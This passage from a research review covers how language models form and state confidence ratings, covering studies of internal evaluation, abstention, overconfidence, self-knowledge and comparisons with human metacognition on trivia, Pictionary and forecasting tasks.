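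The results suggest that the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores that evaluation at the line break and retrieves it at the final colon. Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in a smaller model from another developer and on maths and multiple-choice questions. They also found them, with some exceptions, in a model that reasons in writing.

The evidence for a stored evaluation is stronger than the evidence for the exact route the information takes. Blocking the route from the line break changed ratings only about 11 percentage points more often than the control did. With the longer prompt, blocking it had no effect, perhaps because the information can also travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

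The stored evaluation contains more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, and they compare this to second-order models of human confidence, in which confidence has its own signal. Despite the extra information, the ratings were slightly worse than token probabilities (AUROC2 of 0.75) at separating right answers from wrong ones.

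Confidence may form earlier on multiple-choice questions, because the model can evaluate the options before it picks one. Kumaran and colleagues could predict 39% of the variation in the stated confidence of Gemma, one of the four models they studied, from its internal state just before it answered such questions. That state only weakly predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC2 of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

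### Confidence and the decision to answer

To test whether a model's stated confidence is connected to anything else it does, Kumaran and colleagues let models abstain from answering. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

GPT-4o's token-based confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would later skip. The effect was about ten times as strong as that of the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant information. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when this confidence was about 77%. In all four models, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, even after controlling for token-based confidence, although it was worse than token-based confidence at separating right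 answers from wrong ones.

These results are correlations, so Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma's internal states on 500 questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

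The steering result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which it preferred that answer only slightly. Pushing the model in that direction might make it less likely to choose the abstention option without making it surer of its answer. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, but this measure includes the probability of the abstention option, so the analysis doesn't rule out this explanation.

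### Why ratings are too high

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that inflate its confidence ratings. They tested two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and asked for the rating again. In many cases, the model's preference for high ratings dropped sharply. The researchers selected these cases and traced which components caused the drop.

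Within each model, mostly the same components appeared on all three sets of questions. The components that had a clear effect individually were in the middle and late layers. Cutting less than 1% of the model's internal connections removed 74% to 79% of its preference for high ratings over low ones.

In a further test, Qwen seemed to rate its own answer higher whether or not that answer was right, which suggests that these components do not respond to whether an answer is true. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect", but the right answer was "politician". Substituting right answers like this one lowered the preference for high ratings by 8.5 points on the researchers' internal measure. Substituting plausible wrong answers, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7 points and involved the same ten leading components.

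Weakening the ten leading components made the ratings much better calibrated. The table shows calibration error before and after the most effective version of this change on PopQA, which asks about little-known facts, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Model and questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.49 | 0.11 |
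| Llama, MMLU | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The models were so overconfident that lowering all their ratings by a similar amount would also have reduced calibration error, so the improvement doesn't show that they became better at spotting their errors. A standard statistical correction that only adjusts the finished ratings did slightly better for Llama on PopQA, with an error of 0.008.

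The cases Zhao and colleagues selected also limit the conclusion. For some other errors, substituting the correct answer raised the model's confidence, through a different set of components. Correctness can therefore affect ratings even in these small models. This makes their results easier to reconcile with those from Gemma, because some components could raise all ratings while others adjust each rating to the specific answer.

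### The scale and the wording

Models use only a few of the numbers on a rating scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models questions on general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Most common rating | Share of ratings | Different values used | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 21 | 0.88 |
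| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 19 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 15 | 0.74 |

Gemini was right on only 79% of the answers it rated 100, so the high ratings weren't simply due to high accuracy. Dai and Wang conclude that the rating a model gives most often is partly a default. The ratings still distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

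When two-thirds of the ratings cluster at 100, many pairs of right and wrong answers have the same rating. AUROC2 is then a safer choice than gamma because it counts these ties.

Dai and Wang used a version of meta-d′ to measure how informative models' confidence ratings were on different scales. Every model scored higher on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, and lowest on one from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 1.92 on the 0–20 scale and 1.84 on the 0–100 scale. The advantage of the 0–20 scale may partly come from the method. Dai and Wang counted a rating as high if it exceeded a fixed cut-off, such as 90% of the scale, and the numbers a model gives most often can fall above the cut-off on one scale and below it on another. They also report higher M-ratios for the 0–20 scale, but they calculated d′ from the confidence ratings, so these aren't M-ratios in the usual sense.

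Models also fail to adjust when the scale's endpoints change. On a scale from 60 to 100, their ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. A rating of 90 on that scale therefore can't be converted into a percentage from its position alone.

Wording can matter even more. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. Someone who had tested only the first wording might have concluded that Gemma can't use its confidence to decide whether to answer.

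### Whether the rating is about the model or the question

A confidence rating may reflect a model's self-knowledge or only the difficulty of the question. To distinguish the two, researchers can check whether the model predicts its own successes better than it predicts other models' successes.

Moran and Whiting had models predict whether they could answer each question before trying it. They compared the models in pairs, using questions that one model predicted it could answer and the other predicted it couldn't. If the predictions reflect each model's particular strengths, the more confident model should do better on those questions. On general-knowledge questions, the average rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.04, and it disappeared when they compared models of similar overall accuracy.

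The correlation survived for one set of maths problems, mostly in pairs where only one model had special training in reasoning. The reasoning models had often solved the problem before reporting whether they could. This is a sensible way to answer, but Moran and Whiting wanted to measure the ability to judge one's knowledge without using it.

They also found that the average judgment of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than that model's own judgment, even when they asked the model 20 times. For GPT-4o on maths problems, the AUROC2 was 0.74 for the average and 0.63 for the model's own judgment. This result is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than the comparison of pairs because, as in the studies of people, an average over many raters is less noisy than one rater's judgment.

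Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran a similar test with grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 models which of two sentences was better English and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. If a model can introspect, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found that a model's replies matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar, but that models had no further advantage in matching their own.

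An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), reached the opposite conclusion. As Song and colleagues describe it, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character. The models did this better than other models that had learned the same facts about them. Song and colleagues object that the other models could differ in many ways from the ones they were predicting, so the advantage might come from similarity rather than introspection. They also note that the models showed strong signs of introspection only after special training. Training may therefore produce some self-knowledge that models don't otherwise show.

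Ackerman studied models' choices instead of self-ratings. In his Delegate Game, a model is shown how well a teammate did on earlier questions, then decides whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate. Many of the models tended to keep questions they had answered correctly before, though the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Their choices correlated more strongly with how concentrated their token probabilities had been, at nearly 0.5 for the best model.

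Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, and for some models' estimates of how many educated people would know the answer. These controls don't account for what is hard for language models in general. If models tend to miss a fact that most people know, a model that passes the question on could be relying on knowledge about models in general. Moran and Whiting's comparison of pairs removes the influence of this shared knowledge, which may be why they found so little self-knowledge.

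Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, makes it harder for a model to succeed by judging how difficult a question is in general. He told models that their earlier answer to a question had been wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to anticipate what it would have said. In a 2026 conference presentation, Ackerman reported that on both sets of questions, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed signs of this that other strategies couldn't explain. All three are from OpenAI, so he suggests that the way a company trains its models affects this ability.

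Training can also improve self-ratings directly. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Their published figures imply that GPT-5.2 answered yes for 95% of the questions it got right but also for 77% of those it got wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 53%. Several small models were little better than chance at identifying which questions they could answer, but after training they did about as well as these larger models.

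Park and colleagues also taught a model invented facts before giving it this training on ordinary trivia. The trivia training made the model better at telling which invented facts it knew. A model can't have learned from ordinary text how hard invented facts are, so this result is some of the best evidence that a model can judge its own knowledge.

To investigate what such training teaches, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026, *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*) trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated predictions had almost no correlation with the actual probabilities (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics outside the training set, but the researchers read these predictions from the models' internal states instead of their words.

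On questions unlike those in training, the models mostly predicted how consistently they would choose the same option, rather than how accurate they would be. One model trained on medical questions made predictions that correlated at 0.94 with its consistency on new medical topics and at 0.81 with its accuracy. When the researchers trained and tested it on arithmetic, its predictions correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Consistency and accuracy differ most when a model reliably picks the same wrong option, and on new medical topics the model often predicted success on such questions.

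This helps to explain why studies of self-knowledge have reached different results. A model may have information about how it will behave but not about whether its answer will be right, so it can pass tests of the first kind, like the Second Chance Game, and fail tests of the second. Timing may also matter. Moran and Whiting asked for judgments before the model answered, but in Gemma the internal evaluation that shaped the ratings on trivia questions formed only after the answer.

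### Which human cues have a counterpart in models

Koriat's intrinsic cues have a clearer counterpart in language models than his other two kinds of cue. A model reads the same question a person does and can base its confidence on the question's topic, length and apparent obscurity. Ackerman found that models relied heavily on such cues in the Delegate Game, sometimes instead of any internal signal.

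The nearest equivalent of an extrinsic cue is how often a fact appeared in the training text. A model has no record of its training to consult, so this frequency could affect a rating only indirectly. For example, the model might infer that a famous country appeared often, or frequent exposure might leave a trace in its internal states.

Whether language models have mnemonic cues is more controversial. The psychologists Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer have argued that they don't. This is plausible for the best-known mnemonic cue, how quickly an answer comes to mind. A standard model passes every token through the same layers, so it produces "Canberra" just as quickly when it is unsure as when it is sure.

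Token probability explained little of the variation in Gemma's ratings, although it measures how strongly the model favoured its answer and so might seem to be a substitute for speed. Steering the state just before the answer, from which the model computes these probabilities, also had no effect on the ratings. On this evidence, Gemma's ratings depend little on how readily it produced its answer, as one would expect from Cash and Oppenheimer's argument.

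The state at the line break is harder to fit into their argument. It comes from Gemma's own processing of the question and answer, and it changes the rating. But Kumaran and colleagues supplied the answer in the prompt, and Gemma's states depend only on the preceding text, so the same state would form if a person had typed "Canberra". The state is therefore more like the feeling that an answer looks right than the feeling that it came easily. In people, the first feeling can also be a mnemonic cue, because it depends on what the person has learned and not only on the words of the question.

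Consistency may be another basis for confidence that people and models share. Koriat's theory is that people feel sure when the same answer keeps coming to mind, and Yax and colleagues found something similar in models that learned, through special training, to predict their own consistency. Relying on consistency would mislead people and models in the same way. For example, a person who always thinks of Sydney when asked for Australia's capital would be confident and wrong. Before the training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relationship with accuracy, so the finding is evidence that models contain a consistency signal, but not that their ordinary ratings use it.

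Models that reason in writing can also leave visible signs of difficulty. Moran and Whiting built a simple program that used the question and features of a model's reasoning about its confidence, such as the length of the text and words like "maybe" and "wait", to predict whether the model would succeed. The program's predictions were more accurate than the model's own judgments on three of six sets of questions. For a Gemini model on legal questions, the program's AUROC2 was 0.79, while the model's own judgments did no better than chance. Like the listeners who noticed hesitation in a speaker's voice, the program used signs available to any observer, which the model's own judgments did not reflect well.

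## Studies that asked people and models for confidence on the same questions

People and language models produce confidence ratings in different ways, but the ratings could still be equally accurate. Testing this requires giving both the same questions. Cash and colleagues did this in five studies between 2023 and 2025, and Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) did it with questions about Japan in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*. The models they tested are now out of date, but researchers have since run similar comparisons with newer ones.

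### Football games and Oscar winners

Cash and colleagues recruited Americans online and paid them small bonuses for right answers and for accurate estimates of their scores. The researchers gave chatbots the same tasks through the ordinary chat window. People and chatbots rated their confidence in each answer, then estimated how many they had got right.

The researchers calculated AUROC2 from the ratings of single answers, but they measured calibration from the estimated totals. Their calibration error is the average difference between estimated and actual scores, ignoring its sign.

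In the football study, each of the 502 people predicted one week's games. ChatGPT-3.5 predicted each week's games once for nine weeks, and Google's Bard did so for ten. In the Oscar study, 106 people picked the winners of nine awards, each with five nominees, on the day before the 2024 ceremony. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each did this 15 times.

| Task and group | Correct | Estimated correct | Calibration error | AUROC2 |
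|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, people | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points | 0.52 |
| Football, ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points | 0.55 |
| Football, Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points | 0.60 |
| Oscars, people | 3.7 of 9 | 4.3 of 9 | 1.7 awards | 0.58 |
| Oscars, ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.2 of 9 | 5.8 of 9 | 1.3 awards | 0.75 |
| Oscars, Gemini | 6.1 of 9 | 6.1 of 9 | 0.8 awards | 0.58 |

No group was good at telling which of its football predictions would come true. The chatbots' AUROC2 was slightly higher than people's, but each chatbot made only about 140 predictions, and neither difference was statistically significant.

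On the Oscars, ChatGPT's confidence separated its right picks from its wrong ones significantly better than people's confidence did. But all 15 runs predicted the same nine awards. If ChatGPT usually makes the same picks, one lucky guess counts up to 15 times, so its 135 predictions are much weaker evidence than 135 predictions about different awards. The same goes for the perfect match between Gemini's estimated and actual scores.

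The AUROC2 figures in the table also put people at a disadvantage, because each is calculated from all the answers in a group pooled together. Suppose one person gives ratings between 50% and 60% and another gives ratings between 80% and 90%. Each may be surer of their right answers than of their errors, but pooling hides this because their ratings fall in different ranges. The range of ratings probably differs less between runs of a single model.

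Cash and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC2 for each person and each run and averaged the results. For football, the averages were 0.62 for people, 0.61 for ChatGPT and 0.62 for Bard. These averages are noisy because the score for each person or run is based on only 12 to 16 predictions.

### Pictionary

In the next study, 164 people played a version of Pictionary, a game in which players guess what a drawing shows. Each person saw 25 quick sketches by one of five amateur artists and had 15 seconds for each. The first five were for practice, and people saw the right answers to them. They then predicted how many of the other 20 they would get right, guessed what those showed without getting feedback, and afterward estimated their score. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did the task 30 times.

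| | People | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of 20 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Predicted before the 20 drawings | 13.1 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| Estimated afterwards | 12.9 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Calibration error before | 3.0 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Calibration error afterwards | 2.4 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| AUROC2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

People and ChatGPT got almost the same number of drawings right, which makes them unusually good to compare, and they had predicted similar scores. After the game, people's estimates of their scores became more accurate, but ChatGPT raised its estimate by almost three drawings even though it had done no better than it predicted.

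ChatGPT's confidence ratings for single drawings distinguished right guesses from wrong ones nearly as well as people's did. The pooled AUROC2 figures did not differ significantly, although people did better when the researchers averaged across individuals (0.83 against 0.77). ChatGPT's estimate of the total was still far too high.

Cash and colleagues take the change in estimates as support for their view that people have mnemonic cues and models don't. A person can remember struggling with a drawing and use that memory when estimating their score. That explanation fits the result, but so does a general tendency for models to give higher ratings once they have produced answers. People also improved only modestly. Their average estimate fell by 0.2 drawings, and most of the improvement came from individuals judging their own game a little better.

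ChatGPT's calibration error before the game was small partly because its 30 runs had similar scores, so one sensible prediction suited nearly all of them. People differ more in skill, and each had to judge their own. Even so, predicting a score of 12 for every person would have given an average error of about 1.8 drawings, which is less than people's error in judging themselves before or after the game.

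Gemini recognised about one of 20 drawings per run but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Despite this poor calibration, it tended to give its few right guesses higher confidence ratings than its errors, so its sensitivity (AUROC2) was close to people's. That AUROC2 is very uncertain because it depends on about 28 right guesses across all 30 runs.

### Hard factual questions

The last two studies used factual questions with two possible answers, and each had 110 human participants. The general trivia questions covered subjects such as sport and video games, and the researchers chose facts that would be hard to look up. One question said that 522 baseball players had hit at least one home run in the 2024 season and asked whether more or fewer than 75 had hit exactly one. (The answer is fewer, because 69 did.)

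The other set had questions about sports teams' grades, course ratings and bookstore prices at an unnamed American university. Much of this information had never been public, so neither people nor models could have looked it up. Four chatbots answered each set 100 times.

| Questions and group | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated afterwards | AUROC2, pooled | AUROC2, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
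| Trivia (22), people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Trivia, ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Trivia, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Trivia, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| University (30), people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| University, ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
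| University, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| University, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| University, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Three of the four chatbots had a higher AUROC2 than people on the trivia questions. This is poor evidence that the chatbots monitor themselves better, because people got only 52% right when guessing would have given 50%, and confidence ratings can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. On the university questions, people were again close to chance, and the ranking depended on the method. Sonnet equalled people when the researchers pooled the answers but did worse when the researchers averaged across individuals.

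Repeated runs are a problem here too, because Gemini must have given many of the same answers from run to run. Its trivia scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 questions, when independent answers would have produced about 2.3. The standard deviation of people's scores was 2.2.

The published 95% confidence interval for its AUROC2, 0.59 to 0.64, treats its 2,200 answers as independent. If the runs had been exact copies, only 22 answers would count as evidence, and the interval would be about 0.38 to 0.86. The true uncertainty is between these extremes.

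The contrast seen in Pictionary did not replicate well on factual questions. People became underconfident after the trivia, estimating that they had scored below chance. Their calibration error did not change significantly on the trivia and fell only marginally on the university questions. Haiku's estimates became more accurate after both sets, and Sonnet's after the trivia. ChatGPT was overconfident before and after both sets.

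Cash and colleagues found that models had a smaller calibration error than people in 13 of 24 comparisons and a larger one in 7. Models had a higher AUROC2 in 10 of 28 comparisons and a lower one in 4. These counts overstate the evidence because they include the same people and models several times, for example before and after a task.

The researchers also noticed that models sometimes had a lower AUROC2 than people, but never on the football and Oscars tasks, where nobody could know the answer. They call this pattern highly speculative, partly because the later studies used newer models.

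### Agreement about particular questions

Cash and colleagues also checked whether people and models were confident about the same questions. For each question in the last three studies, they averaged each group's answers and ratings, then correlated the averages.

| Correlation | Pictionary (20 words) | Trivia (22 questions) | University (30 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct, people and models | 0.87 ChatGPT, 0.52 Gemini | 0.05 to 0.21 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
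| Confidence, people and models | 0.88 ChatGPT, 0.48 Gemini | 0.17 to 0.46 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| Overconfidence, people and models | 0.91 ChatGPT, 0.41 Gemini | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| Confidence, pairs of models | 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.64 | 0.26 to 0.83 |

The high agreement in Pictionary is unsurprising, since some words are hard to draw and a poor sketch is hard for anyone to recognise. People and models mostly found different trivia questions hard, and their confidence agreed much less on trivia than in Pictionary.

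These correlations are imprecise because each comes from 20 to 30 items. The correlation between people's and ChatGPT's confidence was 0.88 on Pictionary (95% interval about 0.72 to 0.95) and 0.17 on the trivia (−0.27 to 0.55). These intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two tasks is fairly secure. It is less certain that the confidence correlations differ between the trivia and the university questions, because the correlation with Sonnet on the trivia, 0.46, equals the lowest one on the university questions.

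Models usually agreed with one another about which questions to be confident on, consistent with the shared scale of difficulty reported in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. That study also found that the relationship between models' confidence and their performance almost disappeared after it removed the questions on which all the models agreed.

### Sixty questions about Japan

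Yoshizawa and colleagues tested how confidence ratings change with the form of a question. They asked about 20 facts about Japan, each as an open question, a two-choice question and a four-choice question. For example, they might ask "What is the largest lake in Japan?", ask whether Lake Biwa is the largest, or ask which of four lakes is the largest. They recruited 87 Japanese speakers through their own X accounts and ran GPT-4 the same number of times. The participants and GPT-4 rated their confidence from 0% to 100% after each answer.

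| | Open | Two choices | Four choices | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, correct | 52% | 73% | 73% | 66% |
| People, mean confidence | 56% | 72% | 70% | 66% |
| People, AUROC2 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, correct | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-4, mean confidence | 93% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4, AUROC2 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

People's confidence matched their accuracy closely on average, while GPT-4 was overconfident by about 11 percentage points. GPT-4's confidence also hardly varied. Without answer options, people's accuracy and mean confidence both fell, but GPT-4's mean confidence stayed above 90%. Across the 60 questions, the correlation between the share of correct answers and mean confidence was 0.83 for people and 0.33 for GPT-4.

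*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that people and models were about equally biased on answers they were certain of, but as certainty fell, the models' bias rose sharply compared with people's.

Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacks robust metacognitive abilities compared with people, or at least that its metacognition works very differently. Their main evidence is the overall AUROC2, which was 0.76 for people and 0.63 for GPT-4. But this difference comes entirely from the four-choice questions. On the other two formats, people and GPT-4 both averaged 0.755.

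GPT-4's figure of 0.40 on four-choice questions means it usually gave higher confidence ratings to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Its mean confidence was 99% when wrong and 96% when right. But GPT-4 was 88% accurate, so it made only two or three errors in each run of 20 questions.

GPT-4 got at least one of the 60 questions wrong in every run on this format, and it probably made the same errors each time. Its score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 questions across runs, compared with the roughly 1.5 expected if every question had the same chance of being answered wrong in each run.

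With so few errors, a single question can change the result. In a run with two errors and an AUROC2 of 0.40, giving one error a lower confidence rating than every right answer would raise AUROC2 to at least 0.50, and to 0.70 if both errors had ranked equally before. Running the same questions 87 times shows that GPT-4 is reliably overconfident on these few facts, but not that it would be surer of its errors than of its right answers on other four-choice questions.

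The procedure also differed between people and GPT-4. People answered the open questions first, then the two-choice questions, then the four-choice questions, so by the last format they had already thought about each fact twice. Someone unsure about Lake Biwa could notice whether they kept giving the same answer and adjust their confidence. GPT-4 received each question in a separate call with no memory of the others. People may therefore have had an advantage on the four-choice questions, which account for the whole difference.

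The scores show little sign that repetition helped people answer correctly. If people knew some answers and guessed the rest, their score of 73% on both formats would mean that they knew 46% of the two-choice answers and 64% of the four-choice ones. Practice need not explain this rise, because GPT-4's scores imply a similar one, from 74% to 84%, and it had no memory of earlier questions. Repetition could still have improved people's confidence ratings without improving their answers.

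The researchers also calculated Dayan's meta-I₂ᵣ, which adjusts for accuracy. GPT-4 scored higher than people on two-choice questions (0.27 against 0.21) but lower on four-choice questions (0.09 against 0.27) and open questions (0.29 against 0.37). The researchers split each person's and each model run's ratings into high and low at whichever point gave the highest value. This inflates the results, especially with only 20 questions, so the differences should be treated with caution.

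People took the test in 2023. GPT-4 took it in December 2025, when it was already an old model, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

### Newer models

In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or made by AI. They compared the models' results with those of 1,667 adults who had each judged 20 portraits from the same collection. Fourteen of the models were available in June 2026, and the other five came out about four weeks later.

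The best June models did about as well as adults in their twenties, who got 88.5% right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the July group, got 92.8% right. Confidence ratings also improved. Most June models were overconfident, by up to 29 points, and most gave barely higher confidence ratings to their right answers than to their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and its confidence was 8.5 points higher for right answers than for errors. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, that difference was 9.3 points.

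Kim and colleagues compared confidence with an accuracy score that gives real and AI-made portraits equal weight, although the models saw twice as many AI-made ones. Fable scored 89% on this measure, which makes it underconfident by 5.7 points. But it correctly classified 92% of all the portraits it saw, which makes it underconfident by nearly 10 points. Its average confidence in wrong answers is based on only 15 errors, all of them real photographs that it called AI-made.

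Kim and colleagues say that models have not yet matched human calibration, by which they mean that people are about as ready to call a portrait real as AI-made, while many models lean strongly towards one answer. Calibration usually means how well confidence matches accuracy.

People rated their ability to detect AI images in a survey after the task, while the models gave a confidence rating for each portrait. People who rated their ability higher were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.38), but the survey can't show whether a given person was more confident about the portraits they judged correctly. This means the study can't show whether people's confidence is better or worse than the models', so Kim and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative.

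For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) turned recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions about what an experiment would find. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered them, as did human experts in the relevant fields, three-quarters of whom had doctorates. For every question, both the models and the experts gave ratings from 1 to 5 for confidence, difficulty and feasibility. Feasibility meant how possible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

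The experts answered about 20% of the questions correctly and the models between 14% and 26%, so differences in accuracy can't explain much of the difference in their ratings. The models were right about 20% of the time whether their confidence was high or low, while the experts were right more often when they were more confident. The experts' accuracy also rose with their feasibility ratings, from about 5% at the lowest rating to about 80% at the highest. This is the strongest evidence so far that people can judge their own answers much better than models can on the same task.

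The 80% accuracy must come from a minority of the answers. If experts got at least 5% right at every other level, at most a fifth of their answers can have had the top rating, or their overall accuracy would have been above 20%. Some experts may also have already known the result of an experiment in their own field, and so found the question easy and answered it correctly. Those answers would reflect knowledge of the result rather than skill at judging predictions.

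The experts also succeeded partly because they recognised which questions were easy for everyone. Models did better on the questions that experts rated more feasible and less difficult, so the experts' ratings contained information about the questions, not only about the experts themselves. The models' own ratings lacked this information.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one human tester, and two of the models had better Brier scores than the tester. But there was only one tester, and Brier scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated confidence equal to its chance of being right.

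### Comparisons with published human results

Some studies compare models with published findings about people, without testing people on the same questions. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B with human data that Don Moore and Paul Healy published in 2008, and found that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did.

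Xu and colleagues couldn't get the original questions, so they used science questions at high school, college and expert level from two collections made for testing AI. The models may be less sensitive to difficulty than people, but it may also have been harder to tell how difficult the new questions were. Some models did better on college questions than on high school ones, so the level labels were a poor guide to how hard the questions were for those models.

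The comparison of two ways of asking for confidence is more informative because it uses the same models and questions. A model either answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right, or read them and estimated how many it could answer, without answering any. On expert-level physics, Claude's calibration error was 65 points when it answered first and 17 when it only estimated. The other two models also had lower calibration error on expert questions when they only estimated.

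This supports the simpler explanation of ChatGPT's rising estimates in Pictionary, which is that producing answers makes models more confident. But lower confidence wasn't always more accurate. On college biology questions, where Claude got about 90% right, the error in its estimate rose from 8 to 17 points when it gave the estimate without answering.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) also tested no people in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models a range of tests, on which mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Like people, the models showed a hard-easy effect.

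The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses how old the person will be when they die and rates the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual chance. The models' mean confidence was 34% for the one-year range, where the actual chance was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

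Because LifeEval uses known probabilities, the effect can't come from a few unlucky answers, as it can on ordinary quizzes. It can still come from random errors in the ratings, which Michael and colleagues consider the simplest explanation for the effect in people too. The size of the effect also varied between models. The five models sold as reasoning models had an average confidence of 54%, the same as their average chance of being right. The other six had an average confidence of 67% but a 53% chance of being right.

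### Forecasting future events

People and models also give probabilities for the same questions in forecasting contests, such as those on the website Metaculus. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data.

People and bots could get the same score in a forecasting contest without being equally good at judging their own certainty, because the score depends on both knowledge and calibration. A forecast combines an answer with a confidence rating, since giving an event a 30% chance amounts to being 70% sure it won't happen. The Brier score also mixes knowledge with calibration when it is used for quiz answers.

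Two models can get the same Brier score even if they differ in accuracy and calibration. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.16. Another is right 84% of the time but always gives 100% confidence. It is overconfident by 16 points, but its higher accuracy offsets its worse calibration, so it also scores 0.16. A logarithmic score would penalize the second model's overconfidence far more, but it would also combine accuracy and calibration in one number.

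A bot can score better because it has better information, reasoning or calibration, and researchers can't tell which unless they measure calibration separately. When they combine several forecasts, some individual errors cancel out, so they can learn little from the combined score about the confidence of any one person or model.

### Stable and variable results

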